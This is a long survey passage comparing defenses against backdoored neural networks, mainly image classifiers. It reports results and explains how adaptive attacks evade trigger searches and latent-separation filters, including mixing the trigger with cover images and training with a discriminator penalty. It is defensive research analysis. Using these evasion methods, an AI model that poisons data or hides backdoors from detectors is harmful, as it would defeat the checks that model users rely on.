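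The ABS paper tested its method on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than the six infected models in *Neural Cleanse*. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 77% of test images in the backdoored models. In clean models the best "trigger" worked on up to 80%, but for any one dataset and architecture, the rate was at least ten percentage points higher in the backdoored models than in the clean ones.

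On most of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models, Neural Cleanse detected between 60% and 78% of the backdoors with fixed pixel triggers, even with the full training set. The paper lists 98% to 100% for ABS on the same models, but that figure is the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of models detected.

Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which add a penalty during training to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected all the resulting models, but the defender had to examine 40 candidate neurons in each instead of 10.

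### DeepInspect: a search without clean images

Publishers often withhold training data because it contains personal information, so *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) assumes a defender with no clean dataset. The defender knows only the input size, the number of labels and the probabilities the model outputs for any image she submits.

The defender first generates substitute images by model inversion. For each label *t*, she adjusts an image *x* to reduce 1 − f(x; t), where *f* is the probability the model gives that label. She then trains a second network, a generator, which takes random noise and a label and outputs a change to add to the image. The training rewards changes that make the model assign the requested label to the substitute images, and penalizes changes above a certain total size. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe the defender's access as black-box, but they do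 not explain how someone without the weights would compute the gradients needed to train the generator.

The last step flags any label whose change is unusually small, using an outlier test much like Neural Cleanse's. DeepInspect therefore still assumes a small trigger, though it doesn't need clean data. The generator handles all labels together, which made the search 5 to 10 times faster than Neural Cleanse on models with 1,000 or more labels, but somewhat slower on models with 10 or 43.

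DeepInspect flagged all five infected models in the main test and none of their clean counterparts. On traffic signs it also detected square triggers of every size tested, including one of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Neural Cleanse missed the 16 by 16, 12 by 12 and 2 by 2 squares. But it used the same substitute images as DeepInspect, which probably explains why it missed even the smallest of these. With real clean data, the two methods performed about equally well.

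Another test used a single trigger that sends each image to a random label from a chosen set. On MNIST, which has ten labels, DeepInspect detected this backdoor with three or five labels in the set but not with seven. Neural Cleanse missed all three versions. Here too, the outlier test works only if most labels are uninfected.

### TABOR: stricter assumptions, fewer false alarms

*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined the incorrect triggers that Neural Cleanse's basic search returned for traffic-sign models. Some masks were scattered across the image, some were very large, and some covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, the mask often included extra area around it.

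TABOR adds a penalty for each problem. Here *m* is the mask, Δ the pattern, *L* the loss, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel:

- **Size:** the size of the mask, and of any pattern outside it.
- **Scatter:** the sum of squared differences between neighboring mask values, which is low for a compact shape.
- **Blocking:** L(f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), y), which is low if the model still gives the true label *y* after the defender blanks out the masked area.
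- **Surplus area:** L(f(m ⊙ Δ), t), which is low if the trigger alone, without the image, produces the target label *t*.

The blocking penalty makes sense only if the trigger does not cover the object, so Guo, Wang and colleagues limit TABOR to triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image. They argue that malicious developers usually choose simple triggers, and that a sticker in the middle of a road sign would confuse people too. TABOR reduces false alarms by assuming more about the trigger than Neural Cleanse does.

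The triggers in the experiments were plain squares and the Firefox logo, in various sizes and in different corners of the image. Guo, Wang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and also flagged a clean model, while TABOR identified every infected model but typically also flagged some uninfected labels. On large photographs, Neural Cleanse's reconstruction never covered more than 13.5% of the real trigger's area. TABOR's covered 28% to 93% of a square's area, but at most 27% of the logo's.

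When two triggers shared a target label, both methods found only one of them. After the defender unlearned that trigger, TABOR found the other in the traffic-sign model but not in the photograph model.

### Recovering a range of triggers

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, questioned whether reconstructing one trigger is enough. They planted a single 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and repeated the reconstruction from different random starting points. This produced a wide, continuous range of patterns, many of which worked better than the attacker's own. A model trained on a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between. If a defender trains the model to ignore only one of these patterns, the original trigger may still work.

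Their defender trains a generator *G* that turns random noise *z* into many different patterns. It minimizes

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · I

where *F* is the probability the model gives the target label when the pattern is on an image. The first term is zero once this probability exceeds β. The second term rewards variety, because *I* is an estimate of how diverse the patterns are, and α determines how much variety counts. The defender then fine-tunes the model on images that carry the generated patterns and have their correct labels.

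Qiao and colleagues tested all 51 black-and-white 3-by-3 patterns, counting rotations, reflections and color inversions as the same pattern. With β at 0.9, the attack success rate after the repair averaged 3.4% and never exceeded 5.9%. Unlearning only one reconstructed pattern left a success rate between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the trigger and the random start. This simpler repair differed from the full Neural Cleanse search because the defender already knew the trigger's size and had to find only its colors. Its failures therefore come from choosing one pattern out of many, not from difficulty in locating the trigger.

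The defender needs the model's weights, the approximate size of the trigger and a supply of clean images (8,000 in this experiment). But someone who has just downloaded a model has no obvious way to learn the trigger's size. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their implementation handles only triggers of a fixed shape.

| Method | What the defender needs | Condition removed | Condition kept or added |
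|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Weights and one image per label | An unusually small mask for the target label | One trigger per label, visible in a single neuron |
| DeepInspect | The model's probabilities | A clean dataset | An unusually small change for the target label |
| TABOR | The model's probabilities and clean images | Mask size as the only test | A simple shape or symbol in a corner |
| Qiao and colleagues | Weights, clean images and the trigger's approximate size | A single reconstructed trigger | A fixed shape and size |

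### The side-by-side test of 2020

Each of these groups tested its method mainly on attacks that fit its assumptions. Veldanda and Garg instead ran several defenses against one set of nine attacks. Their comparison does not favor fine-pruning, although Garg's laboratory developed it.

They identified three common mistakes in designing defenses. The first was testing only against networks trained with a single set of training choices. The second was assuming too much about the trigger or its effect, for example that the trigger is small or that every triggered input gets the same label. The third was relying on an explicit assumption without trying an adaptive attack that breaks it.

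The table shows the attack success rate in percent before and after each defense. An asterisk means Veldanda and Garg told Neural Cleanse the target label. Where an attack has three triggers, the figures are for lipstick, colored eyebrows and sunglasses, in that order.

| Trigger and effect | Dataset | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, each digit becomes the next | MNIST | 95.9 | 57.4 | Failed |
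| Fixed noise, correct labels in the poisoned data | MNIST | 100 | 14.7 | 4.8* |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8* |
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.8 | 99.7 | 12.4 |
| Gotham photo filter | Traffic signs | 90.1 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 100 | 96.0 | 38.1* |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.5 | 90.5 | 28.4* |
| Three triggers, one target label | Faces | 92.2 / 92.2 / 100 | 45.0 / 64.7 / 94.9 | 0 / 0 / 8.7* |
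| Three triggers, three target labels | Faces | 91.5 / 91.4 / 100 | 52.4 / 82.3 / 0 | 30.8 / 0 / 95.7* |

Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%, which they called a generous target. Fine-pruning met this target on one attack, the fixed noise. Neural Cleanse met it on three: the fixed noise, the Post-it note, and the attack that used three triggers with a shared label. Neural Cleanse needed help with the label on all of these except the Post-it note, a small sticker with one target label.

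With the cutoff at 30%, Neural Cleanse would pass five of the nine tests and fine-pruning still only one. But this assumes Neural Cleanse is told the target label, which a real user does not know. Without the label, it would pass only two tests, even at 30%.

The sunglasses result illustrates how sensitive fine-pruning is to training settings. Veldanda and Garg had searched those settings for the most effective version of each attack, and their sunglasses backdoor still worked 96% of the time after fine-pruning, which had completely removed a sunglasses backdoor in *Fine-Pruning*. A defense that works on one network may therefore fail on another with the same trigger.

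ABS failed on the triangle and square, the only trigger it could be tested on, because the released program worked with just one dataset and one architecture. The network responds only when both shapes are present, so stimulating one neuron may not reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had already said that such combinations were out of scope, although ABS had succeeded on a trigger made of several pieces. The failure shows that an attacker can easily build a trigger outside that scope. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse did no better on this attack.

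Qiao and colleagues' generator performed worst, although the comparison may be slightly unfair. Veldanda and Garg ruled out five attacks because they could not give the program the trigger's size and location, but in the original paper the trigger appeared at random locations and only its approximate size had to be known. On the remaining attacks, the program ran out of time or did not identify the target label. When it was given the target label for the sunglasses attack, its repair lowered clean accuracy from 97.9% to 77.6%.

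The attack in the first row violates a different assumption, that a single change sends all images to one label. It makes the model label each triggered digit as the next one up, so a search for such a change has nothing to find. The attack also defeated STRIP, a defense that overlays each incoming image with others and rejects it if the prediction stays the same. STRIP missed 99% of the triggered digits.

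The table gives one result per attack, each from a single run, so small differences mean little. The large failures are more informative because most of the triggers are ordinary things, such as lipstick or two colored shapes, that an attacker could use without knowing anything about the defense.

### Triggers that a mask and a fixed pattern cannot represent

Neural Cleanse and TABOR both apply the same mask and pattern to every image. Their formula can represent a large sticker or a blended cartoon, but not three later kinds of trigger.

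**Photo filters** change the style of the whole image. The ABS group used two Instagram filters: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tint. How a filter changes each pixel depends on the original image. The formula can only pull every image toward the same fixed pattern, which makes images more alike, so it cannot represent a filter that increases contrast.

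Filter backdoors worked on about 99% of images and did not lower clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of them, even with all the training images. Veldanda and Garg's Gotham attack is a partial exception, because Neural Cleanse identified its target label without help and cut its success rate from 90% to 29%. Presumably that network also responded to some compact pattern, which is enough for Neural Cleanse's search to succeed.

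**Warping**, the trigger in WaNet, bends the image slightly and adds no local patch. Each pixel takes on the color of a neighboring position in the original image. These colors differ from image to image, so no fixed pattern can reproduce the change.

**Input-aware triggers** replace the single pattern with a separate one for each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran used a generator network to compute these triggers. They argued that research on both attacks and defenses had relied too heavily on "fixed and universal triggers".

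In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested several searches on these triggers. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and compared them with 20 clean ones. The defender had ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 models each method flagged. K-arm is a trigger search from 2021, and FeatureRE is the paper's own method.

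| Models | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The older methods detected nearly every fixed patch but hardly any input-aware triggers. TABOR flagged three of the 20 clean models and three of the 20 models with a warping backdoor, so it did not distinguish between the two groups. Neural Cleanse was not part of this comparison, but it shares TABOR's basic limitation because both search for the same kind of mask and pattern. ABS did better on filters than the other older methods, probably because it also searches for simple image transformations.

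WaNet can evade trigger searches, but fine-pruning almost eliminated it in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues. A recipient who relies only on a trigger search may therefore miss an attack that fine-pruning would have stopped.

### Searching in feature space

FeatureRE applies the idea of a mask and a pattern to the latent representation instead of the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues reasoned that even if a trigger looks different in every image, the network still has to recognize it as the same signal. Some neurons in a late layer should therefore have roughly the same values in every image with the trigger. In six kinds of backdoored model, they found that triggered images shared similar values in the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor.

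They split the model after its last convolutional layer. The first part, *A*, turns an image into a vector of activations *a*, and the second part, *B*, turns that vector into a label. The search looks for a mask *m* over the activations and for a network *F* that alters images, and minimizes

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y)

where *y* is the suspected target label and *t* is the average of the masked activations on altered images. This is the replacement formula of Neural Cleanse, but it now overwrites neuron values instead of pixels.

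Activations have no natural limits comparable to the range of a pixel's color, and without further conditions the search could find a solution in almost any model. It therefore has three constraints:

- The altered image must stay close to the original.
- The masked activations must vary little from one altered image to another.
- The mask may cover only about 5% of the activations.

The defender flags the model if the reconstructed backdoor succeeds on more than 80% of images. This test doesn't require most labels to be uninfected, because it doesn't compare labels with each other.

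To repair a model, the defender reverses the sign of the activations under the mask. This reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.26% across five combinations of dataset and attack, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. FeatureRE also detected nine of ten backdoors that make a model label each class as the next one, a type that Neural Cleanse had failed to detect in the 2020 comparison.

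FeatureRE still assumes a small, constant signal, but in the network's neurons instead of the image. It also assumes the attacker wants the triggered image to resemble the original. It produced more false alarms with looser limits and missed more backdoors with tighter ones. Detection also became much less accurate when the defender had fewer than ten clean images per class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that trains the network to mix the backdoor's activations with those of ordinary features. The share of models that FeatureRE classified correctly fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%. A customer who checks a delivered model's accuracy against an agreed threshold might therefore reject it, but someone who downloads a model without knowing what accuracy to expect would have less reason to be suspicious.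 The experiment covers only one adaptive attack, and a better one might reduce clean accuracy less.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

Every search in this family infers a backdoor when a small change makes the model assign many images to the same class. Normally trained models can behave this way too. In two clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS found antler-like patterns that made the network classify most images as deer. Most deer photographs in the dataset show antlers, and the networks had apparently learned to rely on them.

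Such patterns were weaker on average than planted triggers, but not always by much. Of the 20 clean VGG models in that experiment, two had a pattern that worked on 80% of images, and most of the others were below 65%. The weakest reconstructed triggers in backdoored models of the same kind worked on 90% of images.

The ABS group then scanned 30 public models whose history they did not know. Fifteen of these estimate a person's age group, and ABS found a pattern that made one of them classify 88.1% of test images as 25 to 32 years old. For the other 14, the figure was between 11% and 57%. Liu and colleagues called the first model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

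The 15 models that classify gender show how hard the scores are to interpret. Their best patterns scored between 55% and 86%. With only two labels, a pattern that does nothing can score around 50% on a balanced set of images, so even 86% is less impressive than it seems.

Guo, Wang and colleagues regard many false alarms as triggers of natural backdoors. They exclude these triggers from TABOR's task because, they say, the triggers work less reliably and defensive training can remove most of them. But they also say the Trojaning Attack finds a natural backdoor in a model and strengthens it. If so, natural and planted backdoors differ partly in degree.

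For a recipient who wants a model that is hard to fool, an antler pattern is a real weakness whoever caused it, and she can unlearn it like any other trigger. But the search can't show whether the publisher tampered with the model. The ABS group suggested checking whether the reconstructed pattern occurs in clean images of the target class, which would identify antlers as natural but not a yellow square. However, if an attacker had deliberately chosen antlers as the trigger, they would also pass this check.

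### What counted as a large trigger in 2026

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presents TRIM, a defense for someone who can only send images to a model and read its predictions. TRIM examines each incoming image instead of inspecting the model for a backdoor. It divides the image into regions, repaints them one at a time from their surroundings, and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, TRIM treats the region as suspicious and repaints it before the final classification. The user doesn't need clean images or any knowledge of the trigger.

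The standard patch in these experiments is 3 by 3 pixels and the larger one is 7 by 7. The larger patch covers 4.8% of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.1% if the attacker adds it after the image is enlarged to 224 by 224, the size TRIM uses. In 2019, Neural Cleanse had already tested squares that covered a quarter of a traffic-sign image, and had detected those that covered up to about 19%.

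TRIM did slightly better on the larger patches, reducing the success rate of the BadNets attack to 0.55% with the 7-by-7 patch, compared with 3.3% with the 3-by-3 one. But a single sticker covering more than 25% of the image could escape, because by default TRIM skips regions that large, which are probably the main object or the background. Without this limit, TRIM repaints more of the legitimate image, and in a test on CIFAR-10 the remaining attack success rate rose from about 2% to 8.5%.

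The experiments also include triggers that are not patches. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a blended trigger fell from 100% to 6.1%, which is surprising for a method that works region by region. Repainting a few regions may remove enough of the blend to disable the trigger. The protection also means more errors for ordinary users, since average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% across the five main attacks on that dataset.

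Input-aware triggers remained the hardest to stop. On CIFAR-10, they still succeeded on 16.3% of images after TRIM, while no other attack exceeded 8.1%. After the three competing defenses, they succeeded on between 21.6% and 47.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that these triggers are harder for TRIM because they change with every image, so they are harder to isolate in one region and rarely match the suspicious regions TRIM has stored from earlier images.

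## Attacks on the separation of poisoned and clean examples, 2019–2025

A data collector who uses spectral signatures or activation clustering relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of one class have distinguishable latent representations. She does not search for the trigger, so its size and shape matter less. Spectral signatures, the defense by Tran and colleagues, requires the averages of the two groups to be far apart compared with the spread within each group. From 2019 on, several teams of researchers designed attacks that shrink or hide this gap. The attacker controls the training in one of these attacks and only supplies data in the others.

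### An attacker who trains the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, reasoned that the gap appears because earlier attackers had made no effort to prevent it. Their attacker trains the network with a second goal. While the classifier learns its task, another network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the latent representation whether an input contains the trigger. The classifier minimizes

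L − λ · L_D

where *L* is its ordinary classification loss, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and λ determines how much the second goal counts. Because of the minus sign, the classifier does better when the discriminator does worse. If this works, triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network, and a defense that compares their representations has little to go on.

In the experiments, 5% of the training images had a white square in the corner and the target label. The defender used the attacker's network to compute latent representations, removed the suspicious images and retrained. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining, in percent.

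| Network and dataset | Spectral signatures, ordinary backdoor | Spectral signatures, hidden backdoor | Activation clustering, ordinary backdoor | Activation clustering, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 97.3 | 1.9 | 96.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 97.3 | 1.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3 | 90.3 | 1.1 | 74.3 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.0 | 91.4 |

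With VGG on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures missed 54 of 2,241 poisoned images when the backdoor was ordinary and 1,050 when it was hidden. Activation clustering failed more completely, with its adjusted Rand index falling from 0.998 to 0.0006. The index is 1 for a perfect split into poisoned and clean images and about 0 for a random one. Clustering failed although Tan and Shokri helped the defender by always removing the cluster with the larger share of poisoned images.

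### What this means for a data collector

Both 2018 papers ruled out an attacker who controls training. A data collector trains her own network with the ordinary loss, so the discriminator has no influence on it. Training on exactly this poisoned dataset would have given her the network with the ordinary backdoor, and filtering would have cut the attack success rate to 1.5% or 1.9%. The "ordinary" columns are therefore the better estimate of how well filtering would protect her.

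In the "hidden" columns, the defender gets both the model and its poisoned training data from the attacker, and uses the attacker's model to filter the data. This situation is unusual, because a malicious publisher would probably leave the poisoned images out, and a defender able to retrain could also train her own network to do the filtering. A more realistic case would be an attacker who had tampered with the data collector's training software, but the 2018 defenses were not presented as covering that either.

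Tan and Shokri showed that a backdoor can work without a clear gap in the latent representations, so a data collector cannot assume that every backdoor leaves one. But their experiments do not show that ordinary training on poisoned data would ever produce such a network.

A 2026 test suggests that this kind of hiding does not carry over to a newly trained network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested its defense against an attack that pushes the features of poisoned and clean examples together. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defense and 1.9% with it. The paper's explanation is that stealth enforced by a special training loss is "difficult to transfer" to a model trained without that loss. However, the defense also changes the training in other ways, which may have contributed to the drop.

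The attack is more relevant to a model recipient, who does face an attacker who controls training. Tan and Shokri also tested the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, giving the defender the exact trigger instead of a reconstruction. On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the hidden backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped to 20% (random guessing would give 10%). But pruning had already failed on two of the four networks with ordinary backdoors. Tan and Shokri also did not test unlearning, the most effective repair in *Neural Cleanse*.

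Completely removing the difference between poisoned and clean examples can also be hard. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) planted backdoors in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After each of two attempts to hide the difference, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, even though one attempt reduced the distance between them by a factor of 16. A defender could not easily repeat this test, because she would need examples with the trigger to train the classifier.

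### Poisoned images that look correctly labeled

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who only supplies images. The victim downloads a network trained on general photographs and fine-tunes it on a dataset that includes the attacker's images. Each of these looks to a person like a normal image of the target class and is correctly labeled, but its representation in the downloaded network is close to that of a source-class image with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data, so inspecting the images would not reveal it.

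The main test used ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 800 clean training images per class and 100 poisoned ones. A clean network correctly classified 98.7% of source-class images with the trigger, while the backdoored networks correctly classified only 43.7%. The backdoored networks were still 98.2% accurate on images without the trigger.

The attacker in these experiments knew which network the victim would start from. The attack was weaker when the victim trained more of that network. In a separate comparison, the network classified 50.4% of triggered images correctly when the victim trained only the last layer, and 64.6% when she trained the last three. Saha and colleagues did not test a victim who, like the data collectors of 2018, trains the whole network from random weights.

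The spectral signatures defense was tested on all ten pairs, and the defender was told which class contained the poison. For each pair, the defender removed 135 of the 900 images in that class. The removed images included none of the 100 poisoned ones in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

Saha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images, but that can't fully explain it. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. Because the researchers found none in eight pairs, the poisoned images must have had unusually low outlier scores, so they were probably clustered near the class average along the direction examined. They might still have stood out along another direction.

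The setup also removed the reason to expect a spectral signature. Tran and colleagues had argued that training amplifies the trigger's signal in the latent representations. Here the victim trained only the last layer, so the latent representations stayed as they were in the downloaded network. The result is a serious warning for people who fine-tune public models on images from the web, but it is weaker evidence about training from scratch.

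### A trigger that works on only one class

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked at why poisoned examples usually stand out. They trained traffic-sign networks with an ordinary backdoor, then put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes. The networks gave at least 98.7% of these images the target label. They evidently relied on the trigger alone, which gives triggered images a distinctive representation whatever else they show.

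Their attack makes the network rely on both the trigger and the features of a chosen source class. The attacker adds the trigger to some images from that class and gives them the target label. The attacker also adds "cover" images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the target label. The attacker needs no control over training. When mislabeled images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

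Tang and colleagues ran activation clustering on hundreds of infected networks and used the silhouette score to decide which classes were poisoned. With an ordinary backdoor, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes flagged no clean ones. With the source-specific backdoor, a threshold that caught as many also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. They did not report results for reclassification, the test the inventors of activation clustering had preferred. They also wrote that spectral signatures fail against this attack, but left out the results for lack of space.

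The attack also defeated Neural Cleanse, which searches for a change that works on images of every class. At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of 1,376 target labels and 3,096 clean labels.

### SCAn: learning from the other classes

Activation clustering examines each class separately. If it finds two groups, it cannot easily tell whether they differ because of poison or because of something harmless, such as lighting. Tang and colleagues' own defense, SCAn, uses the other classes to learn which differences are normal. It treats each latent representation *r* as the sum of two parts:

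r = μ + ε

Here μ represents what the object is and is the same for every image in a class, while ε represents variation such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways.

The user first estimates the covariance matrix *S* of this variation from clean images. For each class, she then fits one model with a single center μ and another with two centers, μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates how much better the second one fits:

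J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

The sum runs over all examples in the class, and μⱼ is the center of the group to which the model assigns the example. The factor S⁻¹ gives less weight to differences along directions in which images normally vary, so a class gets a low score if its two groups differ mainly in lighting and a high score if they contain different objects. The user flags classes whose scores are many median absolute deviations above the median, as in Neural Cleanse.

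At the threshold that caught 95% of the source-specific backdoors, SCAn falsely flagged 0.15% of clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. This is a large improvement on activation clustering, but SCAn requires clean data, which the 2018 methods were designed to do without. It may not require much, since clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough in one test. In another, the method still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

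SCAn also needs most classes to be free of poison. With a clean set equal to 1% of the training data, it began to miss infected classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target label. A larger clean set helped only while fewer than half the classes were infected.

### SPECTRE: making a weak signature visible

Hayase and colleagues kept the threat model of Tran and colleagues, in which the defender has no clean data. Their defense, SPECTRE, uses the rescaling that made it possible to detect the whole-image wave pattern after spectral signatures had failed to do so.

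An invented case shows why rescaling helps. Suppose the representations of a class have two dimensions, and the clean examples have a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The attacker's examples make up 5% of the class and lie 6 units from the clean ones along the second dimension, which raises the variance there to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71. Spectral signatures miss the poison because they score examples along the direction of greatest variance, which is still the first dimension. If the defender divides each dimension by the standard deviation of the clean examples, the variances become 1 and 2.71, so the second dimension now has the greatest variance.

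This rescaling is called whitening. The difficulty is that the defender does not know which examples are clean, so she cannot calculate their standard deviation directly. SPECTRE has three steps:

1. It reduces the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, *k*, because 5,000 images are far too few to estimate how 4,096 values vary together.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a method from robust statistics that limits the influence of the poisoned ones, and uses these estimates to whiten the data.
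3. It gives each whitened example *h* an outlier score, hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)). Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, *I* is the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction.

When α is 0, the score weights all directions equally. As α grows, the score depends more on the single direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 as a compromise, so that several unusual directions count. The same score helps choose *k* and identify the target label, so the defender removes examples from only one class.

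SPECTRE was tested on attacks designed to weaken the spectral signature of poisoned images. In one, the attacker divides the poisoned images into groups, gives each group a different one-pixel trigger, and uses all the pixels together at test time. With 500 poisoned images in three groups, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time after the spectral signatures defense, 96.3% after clustering, and never after SPECTRE.

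In another test, the poisoned images had correct labels but had been altered to be hard to classify without the trigger. In one version with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures found one, clustering found 17, and SPECTRE found all 125 despite their correct labels.

Much of SPECTRE's success came from its robust covariance estimate. In a test with 125 poisoned images in three groups, SPECTRE found 123. It found 37 when Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust estimate with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and none without whitening.

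Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples. The theory behind the robust estimate also assumes that clean representations follow a multidimensional bell curve, and it requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε the share of poison. For 4,096 dimensions and 10% poison, that would be more than a billion images. Reducing the number of dimensions makes the method practical, but its success is an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee. Most importantly, whitening can only amplify existing differences between poisoned and clean representations.

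### Suppressing the difference with data alone

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who only supplies data could remove most of that difference. Tang and colleagues had already reduced it with such an attack, but their own defense and SPECTRE could still find the poisoned examples.

Like Tang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues add images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, though their trigger is meant to work on every class. For example, some triggered images of dogs are given the target label and others are labeled "dog". A network that responded strongly to the trigger alone would get the correctly labeled images wrong. To fit both groups, it has to give the trigger less weight and combine it with other features of the image. The representation of a poisoned image then contains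 a weaker trace of the trigger and more of the image's ordinary content, which brings it closer to the representations of clean images.

These extra images also make the backdoor less reliable. Qi and colleagues compensated by using weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time. The variation also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a compact cluster.

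They applied this idea to a blended trigger and to small patches, and compared both attacks with six existing ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 images with the target label. The table shows the percentage of these that each defense removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
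| Blended trigger | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Invisible, image-specific trigger (ISSBA) | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Input-aware trigger | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Correctly labeled poison | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Source-specific trigger | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive blended trigger | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive patches | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without a defense, the adaptive blended trigger worked on 76.5% of images and the adaptive patches on 97.5%. After the four defenses, the blended trigger still worked on 62.0% to 78.2% of images and the patches on 93.1% to 97.5%.

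Activation clustering's scores of zero are weak evidence that the new attacks work, because it also found no poisoned images with the ordinary blended trigger or ISSBA. Qi and colleagues removed a cluster only if it held less than 35% of its class. They removed no clean images in those tests either, so the algorithm had apparently split each class into two groups too large to remove instead of isolating the few poisoned images. With 300 poisoned images, activation clustering found 85.3% of the ordinary blended ones but still none of the ISSBA ones. Its scores near 33% probably mean that it found nearly all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two.

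The comparison is clearest for SPECTRE, which removed 96.4% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack but 6.9% from the adaptive version of the same trigger. Spectral signatures removed 53.8% and 13.3%, and random removal would have found about 4%. The table also supports Tang and colleagues' claim about spectral signatures. The defense found 62.9% of the source-specific poison, but that attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after retraining.

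In further tests with the blended trigger, the correctly labeled images helped hide the backdoor from SPECTRE but made the attack less reliable. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and the attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time after retraining. With 150 of them, the attack still succeeded 69.0% of the time. With 450, SPECTRE found no poison, but the attack success rate before any defense had fallen from 89.0% to 56.5%.

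The attacker also has to limit the number of poisoned images, because the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images. Using fewer images was not enough by itself, though, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images from an ordinary blended attack that used only 50.

The results varied between networks and datasets. Spectral signatures removed more than half the poison from both adaptive attacks on a VGG network, but less than 4% on MobileNet, a smaller network. On traffic signs, they removed 43.0% of the poison from the adaptive blended attack and 74.4% from the adaptive patch attack. SPECTRE found no poison from either attack on traffic signs, but it also missed the ordinary blended, input-aware and source-specific attacks there, so its failure was not specific to adaptive attacks.

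Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean representations when they used the true labels to draw the best dividing line between them. A defender does not have those labels, but a better method might find the difference without them.

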